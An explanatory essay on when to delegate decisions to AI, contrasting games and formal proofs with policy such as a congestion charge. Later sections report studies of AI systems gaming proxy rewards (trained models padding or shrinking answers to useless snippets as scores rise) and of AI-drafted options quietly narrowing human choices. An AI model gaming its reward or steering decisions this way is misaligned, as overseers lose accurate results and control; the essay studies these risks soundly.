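# How far to trust AI with decisions, from well-defined games to open-ended policy

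## What separates a game from a policy decision

People now delegate decisions to AI systems in fields as different as software, medicine and lending. To delegate a decision is to give another agent, whether a person, an organisation or a machine, the authority to make it or carry it out. An AI system's level of autonomy is how much it may decide and do before a person must act, approve or observe. A sensible level depends on both the system's capability and the kind of decision. Some decisions resemble a board game and others resemble public policy, and success at games is weak evidence of success at policy.

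In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. Choosing a move in Go differs in four ways from a government's decision about whether to close every school in the country during an epidemic.

- The objective is what the decision-maker wants to achieve, in a form that lets people rank the outcomes. In Go the objective is to win, and a win by half a point counts the same as a win by fifty. A government that closes schools wants fewer infections, but it also wants children to learn and parents to work, and citizens disagree about how much of one to give up for another.
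- The rules settle which actions the decision-maker may take and what each action leads to. Go's rules fill a page or two and stay the same throughout the game. A school closure rests on emergency powers that a court or parliament may cut back, and its effect depends on a virus that mutates and on families who may meet elsewhere once the schools shut.
- The action space is the set of things the decision-maker can do. A Go player has at most 361 points to choose from, plus the option of passing. A government can close all schools, or only secondary schools, or open them on alternate days, or bring the holidays forward, and somebody may think of a better plan next week.
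- Feedback is information, during or after the decision, about how good it was. A game of Go usually ends within hours, with a winner whom both players accept, and anyone can set up the same position again and try another move. Infection counts trail a school closure by weeks and the effect on pupils' learning shows over years. Nobody ever sees the same country in the same month with its schools open.

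A decision is well-defined if it has a stated objective, fixed rules, known actions, and feedback that is prompt and reliable. A decision that lacks most of these features, as most policy decisions do, is open-ended. Many decisions fall in between, and placing one means judging it on each of the four features.

### Computer-checked mathematics

Games were long the main example of well-defined problems for AI. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a world champion at Go in 2016, and the following year its successor AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Computer-checked mathematics is now the better example because people can use the answers.

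To prove a theorem formally, a mathematician first writes it in a formal language, in which every symbol has one exact meaning. A proof is then a sequence of lines, each of which must be an axiom, an established result, or a statement that follows from earlier lines by one of a short list of permitted inference steps. For example, one step leads from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q". A program called a proof checker examines each line and accepts or rejects the proof. Formal theorem proving therefore has all four features. The objective is a proof that the checker accepts, the inference steps are both the rules and the available actions, and the feedback is quick and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

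The proof checker is an example of a verifier, which is any procedure or judge that determines whether an answer or action is good. A human examiner is also a verifier, but a slower and less consistent one. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), James Manyika's interview of DeepMind cofounder Demis Hassabis, describes how an AI system can work with a verifier. The system translates a problem from ordinary language into a formal one, then keeps revising a draft proof until it is verifiably correct. It may produce thousands of bad drafts along the way, but these only use computing time, which is one reason AI has advanced so quickly where answers are easy to check.

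A proof checker cannot tell whether a formal statement expresses the intended theorem, so someone who understands the mathematics still has to read the statement. The checker also doesn't help anyone choose which theorem is worth proving. Hassabis regards asking the right question as the hardest part of science, and choosing a question has none of the tidy features of a formal proof.

### Why policy is harder to hand over

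In February 2026 Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, said that policy decisions are harder for AI because they are subjective and because nobody can rerun them. These are separate problems, one with the objective and one with feedback, so solving one would not solve the other. If a government could live through the same spring twice, once with its schools open and once with them closed, and publish both sets of results, the argument about facts would be over. Citizens would still disagree about whether the infections avoided were worth the lessons lost.

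The remark fits the advice Hassabis gives elsewhere about choosing problems for AI. In his published conversation with Manyika, he names three things his company looks for. The problem should amount to a search through an enormous space of combinations. There should be enough data to learn the shape of that space, or a simulator that can generate more. And there should be a clear objective to maximise or minimise, such as the score in a game or the free energy of a physical system.

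Epidemiologists have simulators too, and can model closing schools a thousand times in an afternoon. But each run assumes how far children's contacts fall when schools shut, and if that assumption is wrong, all thousand runs share the error. A Go program that plays against itself avoids this problem because the rules inside the computer are exactly the rules on the board. How good policy simulators can become is an open question, and the answer will differ between, say, traffic signals and epidemics. A better simulator would improve the feedback but wouldn't settle what the government should aim for.

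Hassabis also compares two tasks involving Go that sit at opposite ends of the range from well-defined to open-ended. AlphaGo found a great new strategy in Go, and he asks whether an AI system could invent a game as elegant as Go. A system inventing a game has no list of candidates to choose from and no agreed test of elegance.

### Simon on well-structured problems

The distinction is much older than these systems. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, collected the conditions that researchers had proposed for calling a problem well structured:

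1. There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply it.
2. The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state in between within some "problem space".
3. The solver can represent the legal moves as steps from one state to another, along with moves that it might merely consider.
4. Whatever the solver can learn about the problem also fits into such a space.
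5. If the solver acts on the outside world, its picture of what each action does matches the laws of nature with complete accuracy.
6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

An ill-structured problem is one that doesn't meet all of Simon's conditions. He warned that the list was not a formal definition and that problems meet its conditions to varying degrees. His test for solutions corresponds to the objective as defined above, together with a verifier. His legal moves correspond to the rules and the action space, and his accurate picture of the world makes a solver's predictions agree with the feedback it later gets.

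Simon then found that even the problems everybody considered well structured hardly qualified. A proof can be checked mechanically, but a person looking for one may work backwards from an unproven line, borrow an analogy from another proof, or reason about the formal system from outside it. If the conditions for a well-structured problem rule out such unplanned resources, they also rule out much of what people call ingenuity. This still holds after half a century of progress in automated proof, and it is useful for delegation. The solver can search for a proof however it likes, provided that the final check is strict.

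Simon found a clearer example in chess. Every position has a best move in principle, but no player can compute it in practice, so a program chooses the move with the highest approximate score, which may not be the move that wins. The player cannot take the move back, and the opponent's reply is often a surprise, so the player then faces a new problem. Simon concluded that chess is well structured while a player considers a single move, but ill structured over a whole game.

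Simon found the same pattern in architecture. A client asks for a house and names a budget, which Simon said the architect multiplies by 1.5 or 2 before accepting. Almost everything else emerges during the design. When the architect thinks about the heating system, he considers the coldest night the house must withstand, and for an hour or so he has a well-defined engineering problem. The finished building can still surprise its designer. Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, which he presumably did not intend.

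Simon drew two conclusions from these cases. The first was that well-structured and ill-structured problems lie on a continuum, with no real boundary between them. The second was that AI would need no fundamentally new kind of method to work on ill-structured problems, since a solver can alternate between solving a well-structured subproblem and revising the problem in light of what it remembers or observes. He based this forecast on a handful of worked examples, and today's AI systems, which draft plans and designs on request, support much of it. But the forecast is only about what AI is able to do. A system may be able to produce a plan for closing schools when nobody, including the system itself, can establish that the plan is a good one.

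### Rittel and Webber on wicked problems

In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), the design theorist Horst Rittel and the city planner Melvin Webber considered whether anybody can establish that a plan is good. They called the problems of social planning "wicked", meaning tricky and resistant rather than immoral, and contrasted them with "tame" problems such as solving an equation or forcing checkmate in five moves. Three of the ten properties they listed matter most for delegation.

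Wicked problems have no stopping rule. A chess player can stop thinking after finding a checkmate, but a planner stops when time, money or patience runs out, and whether the plan is good enough is then a matter of opinion. An AI system working on such a problem also has no signal that it has finished, so it has to stop when a person decides it should or when it reaches an arbitrary limit.

A solution to a wicked problem also has no immediate or final test. Its consequences keep spreading, and late effects may outweigh the early benefits, so no date is the correct one for judging it. A government might judge a school closure a success when infections fall and think differently years later, when the pupils sit their exams.

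Every attempt at a policy also has real consequences. Rittel and Webber pointed out that a city cannot build a motorway to see how it works and then easily correct it. A system that learns policy by trial and error therefore runs its trials on the people it is supposed to serve. This is the largest practical difference from Go, where AlphaZero could lose millions of practice games without harming anyone.

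Planners can weaken some of these properties. A government may close schools in one region first, or write an expiry date into the order, and either step makes the decision a little more like a game. When deciding what to delegate to AI, it is more useful to know which properties a decision has than to label it "wicked", a term that covers ten properties with a single yes-or-no verdict.

### A profile in place of a single score

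Tasks often have some of the four features but lack others. Poker is the standard example. Its objective is to win money, its rules are fixed and players have few options, but its feedback is noisy because luck can make a bad choice win and a good one lose.

A poker example shows how noisy the outcomes of decisions can be. Suppose a player must pay $100 to stay in a hand, the pot will then hold $300, and the player has a 40 per cent chance of winning it. Paying is right because the player gains 0.4 × 300 − 100 = $20 on average, but the player still loses $100 six times out of ten. Each result is either a gain of $200 or a loss of $100, with a standard deviation of about $147. The situation must therefore be repeated (2 × 147 / 20)², or roughly 216, times before the average gain of $20 is two standard errors above zero. A poker program can play 216 hands in moments. No government will close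 its schools in 216 matching epidemics, so a single good or bad outcome is very weak evidence of whether the choice was wise.

A decision can have some features of a game and lack others. A forester who wants the most timber from a plot has a clear objective and a short list of species to plant, but waits forty years for the result. A charity choosing the headline for an appeal learns within hours how many people clicked, but its staff may disagree about whether clicks matter more than donors' long-term trust.

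| Decision | Objective | Rules | Action space | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move in Go | Clear | Fixed | Known | Reliable, within hours |
| Formal proof | Clear | Fixed | Known steps | Reliable, quick |
| Bet in poker | Clear | Fixed | Known | Quick, very noisy |
| Planting for timber | Clear | Mostly stable | Known | Decades late |
| Headline for an appeal | In dispute | Mostly stable | Open to invention | Quick, but on clicks only |
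| National school closure | In dispute | Shifting | Open to invention | Late, with no comparison |

A placement is therefore a profile of four judgements rather than one number. A single score would help an organisation sort hundreds of decisions, but it would hide information needed to decide whether to delegate each one. The poker bet and the headline might both score in the middle, even though the poker player needs more repetitions and the charity needs to discuss what it wants.

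Management research has moved in the same direction. Doshi and Moore (2025), in *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor*, build on Simon and on Rittel and Webber to describe tasks shared by a person and an AI system along eight continuous dimensions. One is how well-defined the task is. Another is who has the authority to decide, which they divide into 20 levels relevant to choosing how much autonomy to give a system. Their scheme is a proposal for organising research and does not show that eight is the right number. However, separating how well-defined a task is from who has authority over it seems right, because a well-defined decision could be safer to leave to an AI system without the system being permitted to take it.

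### Well-defined does not mean easy

Go has about 10^170 possible positions, too many for any computer to find the best move by working through them. Hassabis and Manyika explain that AlphaGo learned which moves were plausible and searched only among those. According to *The game of chess* (Simon and Schaeffer, 1992), the difficulty of chess is also computational: a player, human or machine, cannot come close to searching the whole tree of possible games and must make the best use of limited computing power. The goal and the rules are clear. By contrast, a family naming its dog has a vague objective, endless options and almost no feedback, yet usually chooses a name within days.

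Here the four features differ from Simon's account, whose sixth condition for a well-structured problem is that the computation it requires be practicable. On his account, a problem can become better structured simply because the solver has become more powerful. That is a reasonable way to talk about solvers, but it is awkward for delegation because it mixes something that changes with every new model with something that mostly does not. Faster search has enabled programs to beat every human player at Go, but it has not helped settle how many lost lessons an avoided infection is worth.

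Deciding how much to delegate to AI therefore starts with describing the decision and its parts, then assessing the objective, the rules and available actions, and the feedback. The next step is to consider the stakes, how reversible the decision is, and who has the right to make it. Choosing a level of autonomy and testing that choice come last. Decisions that are still open-ended after these steps need a separate arrangement.

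## Describing the decision and splitting it into parts

The scale from well-defined to open-ended applies to single decisions, where a decision is one choice that a particular person or body makes from a set of options. A whole field such as medicine or government contains decisions of every kind, so there is no single answer to whether AI can be trusted with it. In government, for example, a pensions office works out a person's monthly payment by applying a written formula to recorded earnings, and a second clerk can check the sum, but a parliament has no formula for setting the pension age.

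A job is nearly as bad a unit of analysis as a sector. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that it was no longer worth training radiologists. *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (2018), by the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, splits the radiologist's job into estimating what a scan shows and deciding what to do about it. In one of its examples, a mass in the liver has a 66.6 per cent chance of being benign and a 33.3 per cent chance of being malignant. Someone must then decide whether to operate to find out which it is. That decision depends on how bad it is to operate on a patient with a harmless mass and how bad it is to leave a cancer untreated, which the scan can't show. A machine could make the estimate while the decision stays with the radiologist or moves to another doctor.

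The same applies to a city considering charging drivers to enter its centre at busy times, as London and Stockholm do. This decision has at least five parts. The city must forecast traffic, decide whether to have a charge, set the price, choose who is exempt, and collect the money from each car that passes a camera.

### Four stages of a decision

Each of these parts has stages of its own. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), who studied how people work with machines, divided the functions that a machine can take over into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Each can sit anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic, so asking how automated a system is calls for four answers. (Scales that number these degrees of autonomy come later, with the choice of a level.)

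Toll collection can be automatic at all four stages. A camera photographs the car, software reads the number plate, a rule works out what the driver owes, and the system debits an account. When a city decides whether to introduce a toll, sensors can count the cars and a model can analyse the counts, but councillors vote on it and, if they approve it, contractors have to put up the cameras. The city might use more AI in the first two stages of this decision than anywhere else, and none in the third stage, the vote.

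Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes people's work instead of simply removing it, and can create new demands for coordination. An officer who used to count cars at a junction now has to notice when a broken sensor shows an empty road. A description of the decision should include these new tasks.

### Prediction and judgement

Knowing the stages doesn't explain why the third is so often harder to hand over than the second. Agrawal and colleagues offer an explanation that starts from the standard economic model of choice. A decision-maker chooses an action x from a set X. The payoff is u(x, θ), where θ is the state of the world, which the decision-maker doesn't know for certain. Before choosing, the decision-maker receives a prediction s, which changes the probabilities of the various states to F(θ | s). The best action is the one that achieves

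max over x in X of ∫ u(x, θ) dF(θ | s),

which is the highest payoff on average, given the prediction.

Textbooks usually treat u as known. Agrawal and colleagues instead assume that somebody has to work it out state by state, which takes time and effort. They call this work judgement, in a narrower sense than the everyday one, and distinguish it from prediction, which narrows down θ. A bank that sees a suspicious card payment needs to predict whether it is fraud, but it also needs to judge how much it would lose by turning away an honest customer.

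Suppose a forecast for the city shows that a charge would save travellers 10,000 hours a day and lead people to give up 4,000 trips a day that they would rather make. If the council values an hour saved at $10 and a lost trip at $15, the charge is worth $100,000 − $60,000 = $40,000 a day. If it values a lost trip at $30, perhaps because many of the trips belong to low-paid workers with no bus, the charge loses $20,000 a day under the same forecast.

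Judgement also determines how much a better forecast is worth. Suppose the true saving could be anywhere from 8,000 to 12,000 hours. At $15 a trip, the charge is worthwhile across the whole range, so the council has no reason to buy a more precise forecast. At $25 a trip, the charge loses $20,000 if the saving is 8,000 hours and gains $20,000 if it is 12,000, so a more precise forecast could change the decision.

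### When cheaper prediction makes judgement more valuable

In the model of Agrawal and colleagues, easily available predictions can leave people with either more or less to do, as an example with round numbers shows.

Leaving the roads alone is worth 10 points to the city, whatever happens. If the city introduces a charge, drivers are equally likely to take the bus or drive around the edge of the zone. For each response, the council doesn't yet know whether the charge would be worth 14 points or 2, and considers both equally likely. Without a forecast or further thought, the charge is worth 8 points on average, so the city leaves the roads alone and gets 10. A perfect forecast of the drivers' response doesn't change the decision by itself, because the charge is still worth 8 on average for either response.

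Suppose the council can think through each response without losing any points. Without a forecast, it should charge only if the charge is worth 14 in both cases. This happens a quarter of the time, so the average payoff is 0.25 × 14 + 0.75 × 10 = 11. With a forecast, the charge needs to be worth 14 only in the case that will occur. This happens half the time, so the average rises to 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 10 = 12. The forecast therefore adds 1 point when the council can use judgement, but nothing when it can't.

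However, thinking takes time, and delay reduces the payoff. If working out one case uses up more than about 17 per cent of the payoff, the council won't do it even with a forecast, so the forecast is again worthless. Between about 17 and 6 per cent, the council thinks only if it has a forecast. In this range prediction and judgement are complements, meaning that better forecasts make quicker judgement more valuable, and vice versa. Below about 6 per cent, the council would think even without a forecast, and would go on to the second case whenever the first looked promising. A forecast then saves it from working out a case that never arises, so making forecasts easier to get lowers the value of better judgement.

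Real decisions have far more than two states. In the many-state version of the model, a machine can identify some states precisely but can't tell the others apart. Each state it learns to identify becomes worth thinking about, so better prediction creates more work for judgement. But if somebody already knows the best action for a state and can write it down, a machine can recognise the state and act alone. Agrawal and colleagues speculate that machines will handle the common states this way. Machines may also handle the states that nobody can predict, since a fixed default is easy to program, and people would handle the states in between. Exemptions from the charge fit this pattern fairly well. An ambulance goes through free under a written rule, and a car whose plate the camera can't read goes through free by default. Somebody has to think about the case of a carer who drives a neighbour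 to hospital three times a week.

*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, a later paper by the same economists (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025), splits judgement in two. Opportunity judgement is noticing that something is worth starting or improving, for example that delivery vans cause half the jams and could pay a different rate. Better tools always make this skill more valuable, because they increase the gain from each opportunity. Payoff judgement is knowing which action suits a given state. A better tool makes this skill more valuable only if it makes success more likely, but it may not, because people put in less effort when they have a tool. In one version of the model, the drop in effort exactly cancels the tool's direct effect on the chance of success. The paper also points out that full automation requires somebody to specify the judgement in advance, so as tools improve it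 may be worth keeping a person involved.

Both papers treat judgement as human work, and Agrawal still held in an interview, *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Euchner and Agrawal, 2025), that only people can weigh values and trade-offs. As a claim about what software can produce, this is out of date. If asked whether nurses should be exempt from a congestion charge, a current language model can give a reasoned answer that balances the competing claims. The distinction is still useful because such an answer reflects somebody's values, which may not be the city's.

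### The congestion charge in five parts

| Part | What to predict | What to judge | Where it lands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toll collection | Which vehicle passed the camera | Little, since the tariff settles it | Near the well-defined end |
| Traffic forecast | How many drivers change route, hour or transport | Which effects are worth forecasting | Fairly well-defined, though slow to check |
| Price | Traffic at each possible price | Time saved against money and trips lost | Well-defined only once the city sets a target |
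| Exemptions | Who would claim, and how many | Whose hardship counts | In the middle, with some clear cases |
| Whether to charge | Effects on the city over many years | What the centre is for, and who should pay | Near the open-ended end |

Setting the price can be an open-ended decision or a well-defined one, depending on what the council asks for. If it only asks for a "fair" price, nearly everything is left open. If it asks for the lowest price that keeps buses above a certain average speed, a program can search for the answer and adjust it every month. But the council has already made a judgment by choosing that target, and bus speed is an imperfect proxy.

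The parts also affect one another. Suppose 100,000 cars enter the centre each day and the city wants 20,000 fewer. With no exemptions, traffic has to fall by 20 per cent. If the council exempts the drivers of 30,000 cars, traffic from the other 70,000 has to fall by about 29 per cent, so the price must go up. If one team chooses the exemptions and another sets the price, their answers may each be sensible but not fit together. Simon's architect had the same difficulty, because the heating was a well-defined problem only until the rest of the house changed. Someone therefore has to put the parts back together, which is a separate task and usually an open-ended one.

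There is no correct number of parts, but a practical point to stop splitting the decision is when another split would not change who or what should do the work.

### Who drafts the options

Splitting a decision can lead people to hand over the important part by accident. Suppose the council keeps the vote for itself and asks an AI system to draft the options. The draft contains three schemes, with charges of $5, $8 and $12 for the same zone. The councillors debate them and choose $8, without ever discussing a parking levy, more buses or leaving the roads as they are. By offering only schemes with a charge, the AI system has in effect decided that there will be one.

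*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In the paper's model, a principal, such as a board, has formal authority over which project to adopt, and an agent, such as a manager, investigates the projects and recommends one. At least one project would be very bad, so neither wants to pick blindly. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability E and the agent with probability e, and each can raise that probability by working harder.

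An informed principal picks whatever she likes best, but an uninformed one does best to approve the agent's proposal, since her own guess could be much worse. If the principal is informed with probability E = 0.2 and the agent with probability e = 0.9, the agent's recommendation settles the outcome in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent of cases, although the principal could overrule every one of them. How much this matters depends on how closely the principal's and agent's interests match, which Aghion and Tirole call congruence. They also show that the agent gains real authority when the principal has too many matters to supervise or too little time before a deadline, and most city councils have both problems.

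This applies even to an AI system with no ambitions of its own, as long as the system writes the proposal, its proposals lean in some direction, and the people who sign have less information about the alternatives than the draft contains.

### What AI systems will recommend

Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, used business decisions to test whether AI systems lean in this way and whether the organisation using one can change the direction. The behavioural feasible set is the range of recommendations a system can realistically produce after its vendor has trained it towards aims such as safety and honesty. An organisation can change its instructions to the system but normally can't change that training.

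Park measures how hard a recommendation is to reverse by the distance between two sets of probabilities. If a system recommends option B with probability p under neutral wording, getting it to even odds requires a shift of at least

½ ln(0.5 / p) + ½ ln(0.5 / (1 − p)).

This is 0.51 when p is 0.90, 1.61 when p is 0.99, and 2.76 when p is 0.999. Nobody outside the vendor can observe how large a shift the training allows, so Park applied pressure and recorded what happened.

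The main experiment used 20 scenarios with two options each. In one, tests at a food plant show contamination that is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either keep producing and monitor the levels (option A) or halt production and find the source (option B). In every scenario, option B was closer to vendors' published aims, while option A served some legitimate business purpose. Each scenario had a neutral version and three versions that added pressure to choose A, through duty to shareholders, a financial crisis, or competition. Park collected 50 answers to each version from each model, or 4,000 per model. The four models were OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

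With neutral wording, the raw Llama model favoured B in 10 of the 20 scenarios and the trained version in 19. GPT and Claude chose B every time. Park then counted how often pressure turned a majority for B into a majority for A.

| Model | Cases that started with B | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 30 | 20 (66.7%) |
| Llama, after training | 57 | 5 (8.8%) |
| GPT | 60 | 15 (25.0%) |
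| Claude | 60 | 1 (1.7%) |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks. Where the raw model favoured B, it did so only 58 per cent of the time on average, so a small nudge was enough to reverse its preference, which does not show useful flexibility. The pressure was also crude. The crisis version, for example, adds that bankruptcy is likely within months, which is arguably no reason to keep selling contaminated food, and a good human adviser might give the same advice despite it. Park's conclusion that better prompting cannot solve the problem goes further than the experiment supports. Park kept the prompts simple on purpose, so the results do not show that a detailed brief with real reasons in it would fail.

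The difference between vendors is harder to dismiss. In scenarios about the welfare of third parties, pressure reversed GPT's recommendation in 78 per cent of cases and Claude's in 11 per cent. An organisation that chose its supplier on price would not have known how often pressure would reverse the model's recommendations.

A second experiment bears more directly on the congestion charge, where the dispute is about whose interests come first. Park asked the two Llama versions to rank shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability in eight business decisions, 50 times each. The raw model put shareholders first in 69 per cent of its rankings and customers first in 8 per cent. After training, it put shareholders first in 28 per cent and customers first in 42 per cent. Training changed the model's priorities but left it about as far from weighting the five interests equally,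 at a distance of 0.316 before and 0.300 after.

These are small models, and stronger ones have since come out. The experiments also had the models choose between or rank things that Park supplied, whereas drafting options means deciding what goes on the list. A system that ranks customers first would probably also favor them when drafting options, but this is an inference.

### Guards and their costs

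The simplest protection is for people to write their own list of options, including "no charge", before they see the AI system's draft. This takes some of the time the system was supposed to save. Consulting a second AI system from another vendor takes less time but offers weaker protection. GPT and Claude differed under pressure but gave the same answer in all 20 scenarios when the wording was neutral, so agreement between two systems may only reflect similar training.

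Park recommends testing a system on realistic scenarios before delegating to it, repeating the tests whenever the vendor updates the model, and not letting the system rank options in areas where its range proves narrow. Generating a few thousand answers is easy, but it is harder to write scenarios that resemble the city's own disputes and to agree on which changes of circumstance should change the answer. If the council then stops the system from ranking options, it also loses help when it may have hundreds of combinations of price, zone and exemption to compare.

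The council could also study the subject more closely. With human staff this has a hidden drawback, because an agent who expects the principal to overrule him has less reason to investigate. Suppose the agent's effort is e = 1 − E, where E is the principal's effort, and the principal's favourite project is worth 1 to her. If the agent's favourite is worth 0.5 to her on average, raising E from 0.2 to 0.6 raises her expected payoff from 0.52 to 0.68, before counting her own time. If it is worth 0.9, the same increase lowers her payoff from about 0.78 to 0.74. Close supervision of a loyal and capable planning department can therefore make a city worse off.

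Overruling an AI system doesn't discourage it as it might discourage staff, so close review takes little more than the councillors' time. A council therefore has reason to examine an AI system's draft more closely than one from trusted staff. Aghion and Tirole also describe a less demanding use of formal authority. A principal who cannot study everything can refuse to approve any proposal until the agent supplies evidence she can check that rules out the worst outcomes. A council could demand traffic counts and bus timetables showing that low-paid night workers could still get to work. This works only for facts that somebody can verify, and it would not reveal that the draft had left out a better scheme.

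All of these guards depend on people wanting to use them. Park suggests that organisations may prefer to delegate their most divisive decisions, because a system that rules out some options spares them an argument. They may then lose the ability to settle such arguments themselves, Park suggests. Park has no data on this, but the incentive is easy to see. For example, a councillor who doesn't want to choose between nurses and plumbers has a good reason to accept the list of exemptions without questioning it.

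## Judging how well the objective is defined

After splitting the congestion charge into parts, the council can place each part by judging its four features, starting with the objective. With the bus-speed target, for example, a program can rank any two prices, but its ranking is useful only if it matches the council's own. An objective can therefore go wrong if people cannot say which outcome is better, or if they write down a number that ranks outcomes differently than they would.

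### Four questions to ask

The council can test whether competent judges would rank the same outcomes alike by writing short descriptions of possible outcomes and asking several people to compare them separately. For example, they might compare an outcome in which buses run 15 per cent faster and night workers pay $8 a shift with one in which buses run 5 per cent faster and nobody pays at night. If any two planners agree on about 19 of 20 such pairs, the objective is well defined even if nobody has written it down. Agreement on about 10 is no better than chance. Planners with the same training may share the same blind spot, so the panel should include some of the people who would pay.

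An objective is also better defined if people can tell when it has been achieved. A formal proof is finished when the checker accepts it, and a target such as "buses average at least 12 miles an hour" can also be met, but "make the centre pleasant" has no clear end point. Lacking an end point is a less serious defect than disagreement among judges. A company can always make more profit, for example, but it can still tell which of two results is better.

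A measured quantity is the goal, rather than a proxy, if improving it would be enough even when nothing else improved. Buses would run faster if their drivers skipped half the stops, but the council would not want that, so bus speed is a proxy. In Go, a win is the goal itself.

Most public decisions also have several goals, and somebody has to set the rates at which to trade one for another. These rates are easy to set by accident. In the earlier forecast, the charge saved 10,000 hours a day and cost 4,000 trips. If an hour is worth $10, the charge makes sense only if a lost trip is worth less than $25. A council that votes for it without discussing trips has acted as though it accepted that figure. If the same council pays $40 a trip to keep a suburban bus running, its two decisions imply different rates, and a program that learned from one would pursue a different objective from a program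 that learned from the other. (Who has the right to set the rates is a separate question, for later.)

| Part of the decision | Do judges agree? | Is there an end point? | Goal or proxy? | Rates between goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toll collection | Almost always | Yes, for each car | Goal | None needed |
| Price, given a bus-speed target | Yes, about speed | Yes | Proxy | Implied by the target |
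| Exemptions | On the clear cases | No | Proxy, such as income | In dispute |
| Whether to charge | Often not | No | Several proxies | In dispute |

### What a weak proxy costs

A proxy can be useful without being perfect, and a simple model shows how much a weak one loses. Suppose a program draws up N plans, scores each with a proxy and picks the highest. Let P be a plan's proxy score and G its true value. Both follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the correlation between them is ρ. The true value is then

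G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) Z,

where Z is standard normal noise that is independent of P. It stands for everything about the plan that the proxy misses. The program looks only at P, so the plan it picks has a Z of zero on average, like any other plan. Therefore

expected true value of the chosen plan = ρ × expected highest of N proxy scores.

With N = 100, the winning plan's expected score is about 2.51 whether ρ is 0.9 or 0.3. The plan's true value averages 2.26 in the first case and 0.75 in the second, so the score can't be used to detect a weak proxy. Someone who could see the true values would do better than 0.75 by picking the best of only three plans, which yields 0.85 on average.

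More search makes up for a weak proxy only slowly. At ρ = 0.3, going from 100 plans to 10,000 raises the expected value from 0.75 to 1.16. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) prove the result above and derive from it that, when N is large, a proxy needs about N^(1/ρ²) candidates to match a perfect choice among N. They also found that this formula greatly overstates the number needed when N is small. At ρ = 0.5, matching a perfect choice among 4 plans takes about 30 candidates, but the formula gives 256.

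In this model, more search never makes the expected outcome worse. A plan with proxy score p has an expected true value of ρp, so as long as ρ is positive, a higher score means a higher expected true value, however extreme the scores become. With a weak proxy, ρ is small and the gains are slower.

### When more search makes the outcome worse

The true value declines only if the plans with the highest scores differ from the rest. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is a trick, such as a timetable that speeds up buses by skipping stops. Each trick plan has a proxy score of 5 and a true value of −1, while all the other plans follow the model with ρ = 0.9.

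| Plans compared | Chance of at least one trick | Expected true value of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.36 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.95 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.44 |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | −1.00 |

The correlation over all plans, tricks included, is still about 0.88. Someone who checked the proxy on a few hundred typical plans would probably conclude it was excellent. This is one form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it.

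Reddy and Karmakar produced this kind of decline in a very small experiment. They used a programming language with six instructions: add one, subtract one, double, triple, negate and square. For each of 60 tasks, they hid a four-instruction program, then picked the best of N candidate programs. A candidate's true value was the share of eight test inputs for which it gave the right output. The proxy was a simple regression that used only the candidate's length, its instructions and which instructions were adjacent, without running the candidate. The researchers fitted it to 1,000 scored programs per task.

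With a single candidate, the average true value was 0.079. When Reddy and Karmakar chose by running the programs, the average true value rose steadily to 0.831 at N = 2,048. When they chose by the regression, it peaked near N = 512 and then fell to 0.104, hardly better than picking a program at random, while the score the regression assigned kept rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found the same curve in 2023 with reward models, which are trained to score a language model's answers.

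The decline did not recur in a larger version of the experiment, with ten instructions and about ten billion possible programs. The simple regression's choices levelled off instead, at 0.191 for N = 256 and 0.184 for N = 4,096, a difference that chance could explain. A stronger proxy, with a correlation of about 0.77, was still improving at N = 4,096. Reddy and Karmakar had predicted a collapse before running this version and reported that they were wrong. More searching with a weak proxy can therefore make results worse, but does not always, and a better proxy helps prevent this at these amounts of search.

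Training puts more pressure on a proxy than picking from a list does, because training changes the system itself to produce whatever scores well. The same researchers trained a small language model to write Python programs, using a fixed reward model to estimate how well the code would do on its tests. The estimate rose from 0.44 to 0.62. The true result also peaked at 0.62, but then fell to 0.06 as the model's answers shrank to useless snippets. In another run, the researchers updated the reward model every 25 steps with real test results for a tenth of the answers, and the true result ended at 0.40. Testing every answer gave 0.46. These figures are rough because each comes from a single run, but the gap between 0.06 and 0.40 is large. Updating the reward model this way works only if someone can observe the true result at least some of the time.

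In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) measured a milder decline in a setting where they could compute the true objective exactly. The proxy score ended at 0.940, while the true measure, faithfulness, fell from 0.731 to 0.667 over 96 test episodes because the system had learned to pad. They also report that an audit of the verifier and a short pilot run predicted the kind of failure that followed. An organisation could do both before it commits to a target.

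### Goals that the score leaves out

An objective can also do harm by leaving something out, even if it measures everything else perfectly. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth analyses a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) in which true value depends on several features of the world, the proxy objective counts only some of them, and all the features compete for limited resources. Maximising the proxy then drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level, because any resources still spent on those features could raise the proxy instead.

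In Neth's example, the true value is x + y, where x might be happiness and y beauty. Resources limit the choice to points where 2^x + 2^y is at most 20, and neither feature can be negative. The best point has x and y both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Maximising x alone leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of 4.25. This leaves the world worse off if it started at (3, 3), worth 6, but slightly better off if it started at (2, 2), worth 4.

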